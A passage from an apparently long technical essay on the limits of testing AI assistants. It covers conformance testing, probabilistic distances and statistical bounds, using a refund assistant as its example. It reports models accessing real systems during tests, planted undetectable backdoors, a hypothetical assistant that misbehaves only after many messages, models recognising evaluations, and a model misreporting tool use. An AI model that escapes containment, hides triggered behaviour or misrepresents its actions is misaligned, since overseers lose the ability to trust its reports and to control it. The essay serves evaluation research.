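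Grok's lower refusal rate did not make it more dangerous in practice, because at that length it could no longer complete even the harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that some of the extra refusals have nothing to do with safety training. Padding did less damage before the task than after it, so its position matters as well as its length.

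The effect of the number of steps in a task can also be mistaken for an effect of input length. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) studied tasks in which each step depends on earlier ones and found that success fell as the number of steps increased. Shortening the context made the decline steeper, and putting all the operations into one prompt left its rate about the same. The number of dependent steps therefore explained the decline in these tasks better than input length did, although the padding experiments show that length can hurt performance without extra steps.

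A shop could separate these causes by running the same requests through the refund assistant in four ways: with the old prompt, with the old prompt plus irrelevant text as long as the email tool's description and results, with the tool described but blocked, and with the tool live. If the assistant fails with the irrelevant text, the added length is probably the cause. If it fails only when the tool is live, the shop should look for what the new action has made possible, such as reading the codes in the sent folder.

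### Tests that reached real systems

Evaluators can also be wrong about which actions a test environment allows. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), some of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet.

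A mistake like this undermines the embedding that a coarse test depends on. An evaluator who believes the tools are disconnected treats each run as a record of a closed context, when the system was acting on the world. The failures are still genuine, since the system did those things with live access. Clean runs are harder to interpret, because the evaluator no longer knows which contexts they came from.

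Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic also searched the records of recent evaluations and found no model that had broken out of its own sandbox software. It did find that models had used faulty settings, but none of these cases compromised outside systems.

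Ending the task matters because a model may try something else when an action is blocked. Reeves and Streader's condition covers only the operations in $D$. If the shop blocks the email tool but leaves the assistant a web browser, it may be able to open the same mailbox in the browser.

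## Can a finite set of tests ever be complete?

Most of the guarantees so far assumed that the shop had seen every record its assistant can produce at the coarse interface, but a real shop runs only a finite number of tests.

Suppose the longest test in a finite set has 20 messages. An assistant could follow the specification for 20 messages, then send a refund to anyone who writes a 21st, and still pass every test. Adding a 21-message test would catch this assistant, but not one that waits until the 22nd message. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2025) makes the same argument for finite-state machines in general. However long the longest test is, some faulty machine matches the specification up to that length and differs afterwards.

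The evaluator therefore has to settle on an admissible class, which conformance testing calls the fault domain, before testing. Given a specification $S$ and an admissible class $\mathcal{A}$, a finite test suite is complete if

$$\text{for every } M \in \mathcal{A}:\quad M \text{ passes the suite} \;\Rightarrow\; M \approx S$$

where $\approx$ means that the two machines give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs. This is the transfer criterion with equivalence to $S$ as the property.

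In *Conformance Testing*, Lee and Yannakakis list the assumptions testers usually make. The specification must have a path between every pair of states and no two equivalent states, and the evaluator can check both on paper. The implementation must have the same inputs as the specification, must not change during testing, and must have no more states than the specification. The evaluator can't confirm these last three conditions if the implementation is a black box. For example, a provider might replace the language model behind a service halfway through the tests.

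### The W-method on a turnstile

In the 1970s, Vasilevskii and Chow independently found how to build a complete suite for implementations with at most $k$ more states than the specification. One of Vaandrager and Melse's examples, a turnstile, is small enough to work through by hand. Its inputs are a coin ($c$) and a push on the bar ($p$).

| State | Coin | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | No response; unlocks | "Locked"; stays locked |
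| Unlocked | No response; stays unlocked | "Free"; locks again |

Vaandrager's *A New Perspective on Conformance Testing Based on Apartness* describes the W-method in three steps. The tester first chooses a state cover $V$, a set of input sequences that together reach every state of the specification. The turnstile starts locked and a coin unlocks it, so $V = \{\varepsilon, c\}$ is enough, where $\varepsilon$ is the empty sequence.

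The tester then chooses a characterisation set $W$. For any two different states, $W$ must contain a sequence to which they respond differently. Here $W = \{p\}$ works, since a push gives "locked" in one state and "free" in the other.

Finally, the tester joins every sequence in $V$ to every sequence of up to $k+1$ arbitrary inputs, and then to every sequence in $W$. If $I$ is the set of inputs, the suite is

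$$V \cdot I^{\le k+1} \cdot W$$

If the real turnstile has at most two states, then $k = 0$ and the formula gives $p$, $cp$, $pp$, $ccp$ and $cpp$. Running a test also runs every shorter sequence it begins with, so only the three tests $pp$, $ccp$ and $cpp$ are needed.

| Test | Correct outputs | What the last push checks |
|---|---|---|
| $pp$ | locked, locked | A push on a locked turnstile leaves it locked |
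| $ccp$ | none, none, free | A second coin leaves it unlocked |
| $cpp$ | none, free, locked | Walking through locks it again |

Suppose a real turnstile passes. It responded to a push with "locked" at the start and with "free" after a coin, so it has at least two states, and by assumption it has no others. A single push therefore reveals which state it was in. The tests have checked the output and destination of all four transitions, so the turnstile behaves correctly on every sequence of coins and pushes, including long ones that nobody has tried.

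If the turnstile may have extra states, the tests have to reach those too. If going one step beyond the states that $V$ reaches finds no new state, there are none left to find. The same is true of each further step, so $k$ steps are enough to reach $k$ extra states. The method adds one more input to check where the transitions out of the last states lead. Vaandrager completes the proof by pairing the states that the same inputs reach in the two machines, and showing that this pairing is a bisimulation.

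Vaandrager also applies the method to a card reader that customers of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO connected to their computers to authorise payments. In 2012 a student, Arjan Blom, found a serious security flaw in it without using systematic tests. The specification has three states and five inputs, and for $k = 0$ the W-method produces 18 tests. One of them, five inputs long, reveals the flaw. Vaandrager shows that 13 of the 18 tests are enough for completeness.

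Testing is simpler if the machine can report its own state. Lee and Yannakakis call such a report a status message and mention that engineers can sometimes get one by reading the variables of a running protocol. With status messages, the tester only has to run every transition and request the state after each one. If the report may be faulty, the tester also has to request it twice in a row at least once in each state. For the shop's assistant, a complete log of its hidden state could serve as a status message.

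### What extra states cost

Before removing duplicates, the W-method produces

$$|V| \cdot |W| \cdot (1 + |I| + |I|^2 + \dots + |I|^{k+1})$$

sequences. For a turnstile with up to ten extra states, that is 8,190. A customer of the shop has many more than two possible inputs. If customers could send only 100 different messages, and the specification were as small as the turnstile's, allowing for three extra states would already take more than 200 million sequences.

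No method can avoid this growth in general. Edward Moore, who introduced the problem in 1956, gave the example of a combination lock. Each correct digit moves the lock one state forward, and a wrong digit sets it back. Yannakakis (2006) explains in a talk that with $d$ possible inputs and $n$ states, the tester must try all $d^{\,n-1}$ combinations. A lock with a six-digit code has ten inputs and seven states, so finding the code can take 1,000,000 tries. If a test suite leaves out even one combination, it can't distinguish a lock with that combination from a device that never opens.

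An assistant that follows the specification unless a customer types a particular six-digit number is a lock of this kind. To rule it out by counting states, the evaluator would need to set a very low limit on the number of states the assistant can have. Vaandrager and Melse object that someone testing a black box usually has no sensible way to set such a limit, because each yes-or-no variable added to a program can double its number of states. An assistant that stores 20 such variables about a customer may have more than a million states.

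### States close to familiar ones

Vaandrager and Melse limit the distance to the extra states instead of their number. Their class contains every machine in which each state can be reached by a sequence from $V$ followed by at most $k$ further inputs. A fault may therefore create many new states, as long as each is within $k$ inputs of a state reached by a sequence from $V$.

If $V$ has $n$ sequences and there are $l$ inputs, a machine in this class can have up to

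$$n + (1 + l + \dots + l^{\,k-1})(nl - n + 1)$$

states. Their example is a model of a real TCP server, the part of an operating system that manages internet connections. It has 55 states and 13 inputs, so for $k = 2$ the class includes machines with up to 9,309 states. A limit of two extra states would allow only 57.

Vaandrager and Melse prove that the W-method and several related methods already produce complete suites for the larger class, so it requires no new tests. But those suites are large. For the TCP server, the W-method joins each of 130,900 sequences to every member of $W$.

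Some methods that produce smaller suites are not complete for the larger class. One such method gives five tests for the turnstile: $cccp$, $ccpp$, $cppp$, $pcpcp$ and $ppp$. These are complete for turnstiles with up to three states. Vaandrager and Melse describe a faulty turnstile with five states, all within one step of the two that $V$ reaches. If the first visitor pays and walks straight through, the next visitor's coin does not unlock the bar. None of the five tests begins with coin, push, coin, so the faulty turnstile passes all five. For $k = 1$, the W-method gives six tests, one of which, $cpcp$, catches the fault.

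Nobody has measured how often the faults in real systems fall inside the larger class for small $k$, and Vaandrager and Melse leave this for future research. They cite experiments in which Hübner and colleagues planted faults in software for a speed monitor and an airbag controller. Test suites from the W-method and a closely related method caught many more of the faults than random tests did, even when the faulty program was outside the class for which the suite was complete.

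These papers do not discuss language models, and the shop's assistant fits their assumptions badly because every different transcript may put it in a different state. States that respond alike to all later inputs count as one, so thousands of transcripts may be equivalent if the shop cares only about whether a refund goes out. But to use the result, the evaluator would have to know that no behaviour appears only after some particular series of ten messages, which is one of the things the evaluator was running the tests to find out.

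### Systems with more than one correct answer

The original W-method works only for machines that always respond to the same inputs in the same way. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) extends it to non-deterministic automata and to weighted automata, which assign a number to each input sequence. In the paper's theory, a test reveals that number exactly. An evaluator of a language model sees only one sample of what it might write in each conversation, and so has to estimate the probabilities from repeated runs and allow for sampling error.

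A specification may also allow several answers on purpose. Many testers handle this with a relation called ioco (input-output conformance), which Jan Tretmans developed in the 1990s. It separates inputs, which the environment controls and the system cannot refuse, from outputs, which the system controls. In *Conformance testing with labelled transition systems*, Tretmans (1996) also explicitly states his test hypothesis, the assumption that some formal model describes the real device correctly, even though nobody knows which one.

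An ioco tester can observe silence as well as outputs. A system is quiescent if it can produce no output and take no internal step until it receives another input. Testers write this observation as $\delta$, and in practice they wait for a fixed time before recording it. A suspension trace is a trace that may include such silences. An implementation $M$ that accepts every input conforms to $S$ if, for every suspension trace $w$ of $S$,

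$$\text{out}(M \text{ after } w) \subseteq \text{out}(S \text{ after } w)$$

where $\text{out}$ is the set of possible next outputs, including $\delta$.

Suppose the shop's specification allows the assistant to answer a refund request by either granting or declining it. An assistant that always declines conforms, but one that sometimes doesn't answer does not. Conformance only covers sequences that appear in the specification, so if the specification doesn't mention photographs, the assistant may do anything after a customer sends one. Tretmans wanted to give designers this freedom, but if a shop adds a new kind of input without updating the specification, the assistant's response to that input goes untested.

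Tretmans generates tests by repeatedly choosing to stop, to send an input that the specification includes, or to wait and compare the output with what the specification allows. He proves that these tests never fail a conforming system and that the set of all such tests can detect every system that doesn't conform. The proofs are for an earlier relation, ioconf, under which a tester observes silence only at the end of a run. The full set of tests is almost always infinite, so any finite selection can find faults but cannot rule them out. The system may also respond differently each time, so a tester would in theory have to repeat each test infinitely often.

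### Passing ioco tests without refining the specification

An engineering team may use refinement to check a design and ioco to test the finished product. *The Best of Both Worlds* (van Spaendonck and Willemse, 2023) shows that neither failures refinement nor ioco implies the other, so the two checks can disagree.

One of their examples uses the refund assistant. A customer sends the same request twice, and the specification allows the assistant to treat the first request in either of two ways. It may prepare an acknowledgement, and if the second request arrives before the acknowledgement goes out, it grants the refund. Or it may stay silent, in which case it declines the second request.

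Suppose an implementation stays silent after the first request and grants the refund after the second. It is a failures refinement of the specification, because the specification allows silence after the first request and also has the trace ⟨request, request, grant⟩. Failures record refusals only at the end of a trace, but an ioco tester also observes the silence between the two requests, which shows that no acknowledgement was on its way. The specification allows only declining after that silence, so the implementation fails the test.

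An implementation can also pass every ioco test without being a refinement. This happens if it accepts an input that the specification leaves out. The tests never include that input, but accepting it gives the implementation a trace that the specification lacks.

It can happen even when the inputs match. Suppose the specification keeps both granting and declining open until the assistant answers, while the implementation silently settles on one beforehand. Both have the same possible outputs, so ioco finds no difference. But once the implementation has settled on declining, it refuses to grant, and the specification never comes to rest in a state that refuses to grant. A tester can observe the difference only by blocking an output, as in the experiment with held refund calls, and ioco testers don't block outputs.

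Van Spaendonck and Willemse also find conditions under which the two relations agree. Every failures refinement conforms if the specification accepts inputs only when it is quiescent and the implementation cannot keep taking internal steps forever. A chatbot meets the first condition if users can write only after it has finished replying, but not if they can interrupt it.

An implementation that conforms to its specification under ioco is also a failures refinement of it if three conditions hold. Both systems must accept inputs on the same terms, either at all times or exactly when they are quiescent. The specification must not be able to take internal steps forever. It must also be able to settle silently on any output it can give, making that output the only one possible. However, a finite test run can't establish conformance, because conformance requires passing every possible ioco test.

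One trial of the theory used a controller for medical imaging equipment at Philips, with a specification of 25 states and 54 transitions. Of six faulty versions of the program, five each ignored one randomly chosen input that should have changed the state, and the sixth sometimes failed to respond when it should have. Each version went through 100 random test runs of up to 200 actions. The tests never failed the correct program. They caught one faulty version in 96% of runs and the other five in every run, after an average of between 8 and 45 actions. These faults affected ordinary use of the controller, so random tests were likely to run into them. Random tests have a much harder time finding a combination lock fault, which appears only after a specific sequence of inputs.

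### From some inputs to all of them

Marie-Claude Gaudel and colleagues proposed another way to get from a finite set of tests to a general conclusion. They start from the set of all possible tests, which is usually infinite, and add explicit hypotheses about the program until a finite set is enough. Stronger hypotheses leave fewer tests to run, and in the extreme case, assuming that the program is correct leaves none.

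Two kinds of hypothesis do most of the work. A uniformity hypothesis covers a set $D$ of inputs that the program presumably treats alike, so that one test can stand for the whole set:

$$\big(\exists x \in D:\ \text{pass}(x)\big) \;\Rightarrow\; \big(\forall x \in D:\ \text{pass}(x)\big)$$

A regularity hypothesis concerns size. If the program is correct on every input up to size $k$, it is correct on larger ones too:

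$$\big(\forall x:\ |x| \le k \Rightarrow \text{pass}(x)\big) \;\Rightarrow\; \big(\forall x:\ \text{pass}(x)\big)$$

With ordinary software, a programmer can often support these hypotheses by reading the code. If a program compares a refund with a limit of 100 and does nothing else with the amount, refunds of 20 and 30 follow the same path. If it handles a list of orders with a loop that treats each order separately, correct results on short lists are good evidence that it handles long ones correctly.

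Evaluators of language models often rely on similar hypotheses without stating them. They test one wording of a request and assume the model will treat other wordings the same way, or they test short conversations and draw conclusions about long ones. Reading the code does not help to check these assumptions, because a neural network performs the same kinds of calculation on every prompt, whether it grants the request or declines it.

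Experiments have contradicted some versions of these hypotheses. In Cartagena and Teixeira's study, GPT-5.2 was sensitive to prompts that name the tools, which counts against uniformity across wordings. The padding experiments by Hadeliya and colleagues count against regularity in length. Neither result excludes narrower hypotheses, such as that a model treats two spellings of a customer's name alike, but the evaluator needs some evidence for each.

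A shop can also make a hypothesis true by changing the system around the model. Customers could fill in a form with an order number and a reason from a fixed list, and an ordinary program could turn the form into a prompt, so the wording would never vary. The shop could also start a fresh session for each request and end it after five messages, so no conversation is longer than the longest test.

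With a strict limit on length, the impossibility argument from the start of this section no longer applies, because only finitely many conversations are possible. But a length limit alone still leaves too many to test in practice. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ different ten-token prompts. If the form allows only a few thousand different prompts, the shop can try them all, although it has to run each one several times if the model samples its answers.

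### Behaviour that no feasible search will find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) shows that finding hidden behaviour can be infeasible even for a tester who chooses queries cleverly, as the adversary did against the chess models. The hidden behaviour is a backdoor, which somebody plants in a model and can later trigger with a secret. The result concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, and relies on standard cryptographic assumptions.

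Someone can plant a backdoor in a model by making it check each input for a digital signature, a pattern that is easy to verify but infeasible to produce without a secret key. On inputs without a valid signature, the backdoored model behaves exactly like the original. A tester who used only queries to find an input on which the two models differ would have forged a signature.

For the shop, this means a clean assistant and one with such a backdoor could give the same answers in every test that anyone could feasibly run. Extending the result from classifiers to an assistant with tools is an extra step, but the same kind of check could run before a refund command. If the admissible class contains both assistants, no feasible test suite is complete. If the evaluator excludes the one with the backdoor, a complete suite may exist, but its completeness depends on that exclusion, which, as with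 P and Q, the test results can't justify.

The same problem arises without cryptography. The faulty turnstile with five states passed a suite that was complete for three, and nothing in the results showed the extra states. Cryptography makes the problem worse because a signature check is a short program, so a limit on system size tight enough to exclude it would also exclude many harmless systems.

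Goldwasser and colleagues show that somebody could plant a backdoor, not that ordinary training produces one. The faults in the Philips controller were easy to find because nobody had tried to hide them. To exclude a planted backdoor, the shop would need evidence about the model's origin, such as who trained it and who could change its weights afterwards. Inspecting the weights may not be enough, because Goldwasser and colleagues could hide a backdoor in some simple kinds of model even from somebody who can read every weight.

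## What if the two interfaces match only approximately?

A test bench rarely reproduces deployment exactly. The shop's mock payment service may word its replies differently from the real one. Even two runs of the same test can differ, because the assistant samples its words. By an exact standard, the two settings don't match. To find out how much the mismatch could matter, the shop needs probabilities as well as sets of possible records.

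A natural way to define an approximate embedding, though not a standard one in process theory, is to require that for each system and each coarse context $x$, the probability of any event differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between the coarse records in $x$ and the fine records in $e(x)$ after $r$ has removed the extra detail. Any failure rate at the coarse interface is then within $\varepsilon$ of the rate at the finer one, in the contexts that $e$ produces. A failure here is any run in which the assistant does something wrong, not a trace paired with a refusal set.

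### Why exact probabilities are too strict

Larsen and Skou extended bisimulation to probabilities in 1991. Their definition is simplest for a labelled Markov chain, in which each state has a label that the observer sees and fixed probabilities of moving to each possible next state. An equivalence relation on the states is a probabilistic bisimulation if any two related states $s$ and $t$ have the same label and, for every class $C$ of related states,

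$$\tau(s)(C) = \tau(t)(C)$$

where $\tau(s)(C)$ is the probability of moving from $s$ into $C$.

Suppose one assistant grants borderline refunds with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.500001. No customer would notice the difference, but the two assistants are not bisimilar. *Logical, Metric, and Algorithmic Characterisations of Probabilistic Bisimulation* (2011) points out that the definition of bisimilarity treats probabilities like labels, so a negligible difference in probability counts as much as a different action.

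### Distances between behaviours

Desharnais and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance between 0 and 1. To find it, imagine running two systems side by side and linking their random choices in whichever way makes a visible difference least likely. The distance is the probability that their labels ever differ. It is 1 if the labels differ already, and otherwise

$$\delta(s,t) = \min_{\omega} \sum_{u,v} \omega(u,v)\,\delta(u,v)$$

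Here $\omega$ ranges over the couplings of the two systems' next steps, which are joint distributions that leave each system's own probabilities unchanged. The distance is the smallest solution of these equations, and it is 0 exactly when the states are bisimilar.

A small change in the probabilities may produce a small or a very large distance between two processes. Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains*, illustrate this with coins. One process tosses a fair coin until it lands on tails, and the other does the same with a coin whose chance of tails is $0.5 + \varepsilon$. The distance between them is $\varepsilon/(0.5+\varepsilon)$, or about 0.002 if $\varepsilon$ is 0.001. But if the tossing never stops, the distance is 1 for every $\varepsilon$ above zero, because the coins must eventually land differently, even if their tosses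 are linked to match as often as possible.

The same happens with two assistants, one that never sends an unauthorised refund and one that has a one-in-a-million chance of sending one at each step. If they run forever, the second is certain to send one, so their distance is 1. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) shows exactly when such jumps occur and gives an efficient algorithm to check for them. For two bisimilar states, the distance stays small under small changes exactly when some way of linking the systems is certain to bring them into the same state. The coins tossed until tails satisfy this condition because both processes end in the same final state.

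One way to prevent jumps is to give later steps less weight. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, do this for decision processes, where an agent chooses actions and receives rewards. Their distance is

$$d(s,s') = \max_a \big( c_R\,|r^a_s - r^a_{s'}| + c_T\,T_K(d)(P^a_s, P^a_{s'}) \big)$$

The first term compares the immediate rewards of action $a$. In the second, $T_K(d)$ is the lowest average distance between next states over all couplings. The constant $c_T$, which is below 1, shrinks the effect of each further step. This suits an agent whose early rewards matter more than its late ones, but it fits a safety requirement badly. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, an unauthorised refund at step 1,000 has a weight of about 0.00004, although it costs the shop as much as one at step 1.

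Computing these distances requires a model of both systems. The shop doesn't have one, but it can derive cruder limits from test results and a few assumptions.

### A clean run of 3,000 tests

Suppose the assistant fails with probability $p$ on each test, independently of the others. The probability that $n$ tests all come out clean is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

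$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 clean tests, the shop can therefore put the failure rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, a run of 3,000 tests would be clean less than one time in 20. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives 29, 299 and 2,995 as the numbers of clean trials needed for limits of 10%, 1% and 0.1%.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, but evaluators often write a few templates and paraphrase each one many times. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction from survey statistics. With $m$ prompts per template and a correlation of $\rho$ between their results, $n$ prompts are worth roughly

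$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If the shop's 3,000 tests are 120 templates with 25 paraphrases each and the correlation is 0.1, they are worth about 880, and the limit rises to about 0.34%. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

The shop is also unlikely to see 3,000 clean tests in a row. More often, it finds a failure, plans a repair and continues testing. It then needs to know the probability of meeting a kind of failure it has not seen yet. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed an upper limit on this probability in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. Unlike an ordinary confidence limit, it remains valid when a developer checks it after every test and stops once it is low enough.

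They tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 types. Bringing the limit on unseen types below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average. Using an automatic grader and checking only some of its verdicts reduced the number of carefully checked sessions to 896 but raised the total to 8,943.

### When customers differ from the tests

These limits apply only to the distribution of situations that the tests came from. Kaur points out that a clean result places no limit on failures in deployment without some assumption that links deployment to that distribution. The failures could all occur in situations that are very rare in the tests but very common among customers.

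Let $Q(x)$ be the probability of situation $x$ in the tests, $P(x)$ its probability in deployment, and $f(x)$ the probability that the assistant fails in it. Suppose there is a set $A$ of covered situations, each at most $B$ times likelier in deployment than in the tests, and that a share $\eta$ of real use lies outside $A$. Then

$$\sum_x P(x) f(x) \;\le\; B\sum_{x \in A} Q(x) f(x) + \eta \;\le\; Bq + \eta$$

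where $q$ is the failure rate in the tests. The first step replaces $P(x)$ with $B\,Q(x)$ inside $A$ and assumes that the assistant always fails outside it.

With $q$ at 0.1%, $B$ at 20 and $\eta$ at 5%, the limit is 2% + 5% = 7%. Running ten times as many clean tests would reduce the 2% to 0.2% but leave the 5% unchanged. To reduce the 5%, the shop has to test more kinds of situation or keep the assistant out of untested ones, for example by passing those customers to a human.

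A factor of 20 can easily arise. Suppose one simulated customer in 1,000 says the identity code never arrived, but one real customer in 50 does. Any fault in how the assistant handles that message will show up 20 times as often in deployment as in the tests.

Li and colleagues also allow the two distributions to differ, provided the tester knows the ratio $P(x)/Q(x)$ and it never exceeds some limit. They then weight each failure by its ratio. A tester who deliberately oversamples some kinds of task knows these ratios, but a shop can't know them if it is guessing what future customers will ask. Two sets of conversations can contain the same share of refund requests and still differ in the details that cause failures, so comparing broad categories is not enough.

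The derivation also uses the same $f(x)$ for tests and deployment. This is reasonable only if $x$ includes everything the assistant can react to, such as the wording of tool results.

### Small differences over many steps

Now suppose each step of a run is nearly the same on the test bench as in deployment. The usual measure of the difference between two distributions is total variation,

$$TV(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

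which equals the largest gap between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any event. If the total variation at each step is at most $\varepsilon$ after every shared history, the total variation between whole runs of $H$ steps is at most $H\varepsilon$.

We can see why by linking the random choices in the two settings so that the two runs stay identical as often as possible. If the runs have been identical so far, they separate at the next step with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The probability that they separate within $H$ steps is therefore at most $H\varepsilon$, so the probability of any event differs between the two settings by at most $H\varepsilon$. *PSG* (2026), a paper on ranking recommendations, uses the same argument to show that building a list two items at a time halves the number of steps in which errors can accumulate.

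With $\varepsilon$ at 0.001, two 50-step runs differ by at most 5%. At 1,000 steps the bound is 100%, which holds for any two systems. A slightly sharper bound, $1-(1-\varepsilon)^H$, gives 63%, and some systems do differ by that much. For example, if an assistant never sends an unauthorised refund on the test bench but sends one with probability 0.001 at each step in deployment, 63% of its 1,000-step runs will contain at least one.

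The number of steps depends on whether a step is a message or a token. Fifty messages may contain several thousand tokens, so a limit of 0.001 per token would be useless for the same conversation.

The difference doesn't have to be small after every possible history. In a version for Markov chains, *Reinforcement Learning Based Robust Policy Design for Relay and Power Optimization* (2022) averages the difference at each step over the states that one of the two systems reaches. An evaluator could compute that average from runs on the test bench, but would still need to know what the assistant would do next in deployment from the same point.

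### Telling tests from deployment

The shop could also measure the difference between the two settings as a whole. Mix equal numbers of test and deployment situations, and let a classifier guess where each one came from. If it guesses "deployment" for the situations in a set $A$, its accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}P(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1-Q(A)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(P(A)-Q(A)\big)$$

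The best possible classifier chooses $A$ to make the gap $P(A)-Q(A)$ as large as possible, and the largest gap is the total variation. *Mimic and Classify* (2018) states the equivalent formula for the classifier's error and describes it as folklore. Rearranged, the formula is

$$TV(P,Q) = 2 \times \text{best accuracy} - 1$$

If the assistant fails with the same probability whenever it faces the same situation, its failure rates in the two settings can differ by at most this amount. A best accuracy of 60% allows a gap of 20 percentage points, so an assistant that fails in 0.1% of tests might fail in 20.1% of real conversations. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.01 percentage points, the best accuracy must be no higher than 50.005%.

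Nobody has the best possible classifier, and the accuracy of any other classifier gives only a lower limit on the total variation, as *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) explains. If a trained classifier reaches only 50% accuracy, the two settings may be identical, or the classifier may have missed a difference that the assistant detects. Even with the best possible classifier, the shop would need about 100 million examples to reduce the standard error of its measured accuracy to 0.005 percentage points.

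High accuracy is easier to interpret. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own runs into evaluations and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the runs from each group of traditional evaluations as evaluations, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The total variation between each group and real use is therefore at least 93.5 percentage points, so this method can guarantee almost nothing about how their failure rates compare. The actual rates may still be close, because GPT-5.2 relied largely on cues such as exam-style questions, which may have no effect on the failures of interest.

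### Replayed conversations and simulated tools

Williams and colleagues reduce the mismatch by starting from real conversations. They cut off a user's conversation with an earlier model after one of the user's messages and let the new model write the next reply. They use the share of replies that contain some kind of misbehaviour to forecast its rate in deployment.

For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the rates in real use. Their largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at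 least 1.5, the forecasts had smaller errors than that assumption in 8 cases.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 to replay conversations from its own deployment. Because these prompts came from the right deployment, any remaining error came from differences between the replay software and the real product. For these models, those differences caused most of the largest errors and mattered more than changes in what users asked. With a perfect replay environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

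Tools make replay harder. An unreleased model can't safely act on live systems, and rebuilding the exact state of every outside service is often impossible. For about 120,000 internal coding sessions, Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tool results. They then gave a judge based on GPT-5.4 the real and simulated endings of the same session to test whether it could pick the real one. With a basic simulator, it wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulator could use the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

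The judge was therefore right in 50.5% of pairs. If no judge could do better, the total variation would be at most one percentage point, because seeing both endings helps at least as much as seeing one. That still allows a gap of 1,000 cases per 100,000 runs. In ChatGPT, each of the nine kinds of disallowed content that the study compared with older tests occurred in between 3.7 and 110.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies. A one-point gap could hide all of these, and a better judge might find a larger gap.

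Comparing rates of misbehaviour directly is therefore more informative. Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's coding sessions with the simulated tools and found rates similar to those in the real sessions.

Simulated tools often reproduce errors inaccurately. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated and real versions of 14 tools from the office software Lark on 50 real interactions, half of which had failed. Before each comparison, the researchers put the simulator into the state the real tool had been in. Simulators built from documentation alone returned generic errors where the real server returned specific codes, while those built from observed behaviour came much closer. If the shop's real payment service reports that a refund has already gone out, but the mock returns only "error", the assistant might sensibly try again in the test but pay the customer twice in deployment, or the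 reverse.

*EnvSimBench* (2026) tests language models as simulators rather than as agents. A shop that relies on simulated tools also has to test its simulator, because its conclusions about the assistant depend on how the simulator behaves.

### Common failures and rare ones

How useful the four limits are depends on how rare the failure has to be. The table shows what each would require to keep the failure rate to at most 1% and to at most one in 10 million. The second row keeps the factor of 20 and allows half of the maximum failure rate for situations outside the tests.

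| Evidence | Limit of 1% | Limit of one in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Clean tests from the deployment distribution | 299 tests | 30 million tests |
| Clean tests from a different distribution | 12,000 tests; 0.5% of use not covered | 1.2 billion tests; one use in 20 million not covered |
| Small differences over 50 steps | 0.02% per step | 0.0000002% per step |
| Accuracy of the best possible classifier | 50.5% | 50.000005% |

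The first two rows limit the failure rate itself. The other two limit only the gap between tests and deployment, so the shop would also need to know the failure rate in its tests.

The first two limits are practical for common failures, such as quoting the wrong refund policy. The limit for many steps can help with short runs if the evaluator can measure the difference at each step. The classifier is mainly useful as a warning, since high accuracy shows that the shop can't rely on the two settings being similar. None of the four helps with a failure so grave that even one in 10 million is too many.

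Such failures matter because there are so many users. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that events nobody saw during development can become prominent in deployment. A failure that occurs in one in 10 million conversations would happen about 100 times in a billion.

### Estimating rare behaviour

Several methods try to estimate such probabilities with fewer tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate, for each query, the probability that the model responds badly, because a single reply would not distinguish a model that always declines a request from one that complies once in a thousand times. They then take the ten highest probabilities, fit a line that relates them to the number of queries, and extend the line to much larger numbers of queries.

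One set of tests used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000. For requests about dangerous substances, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a broader comparison, the method underestimated the highest risk 34% of the time. The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so it can extend test results to a larger number of queries but not to untested kinds of situations.

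Importance sampling makes rare events more common in the sample, then weights them to correct for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies it to one query at a time. The researchers alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, collect its harmful replies, and weight each reply by how much less likely the original model was to write it. This requires access to the model's internals, which a business using someone else's service does not have.

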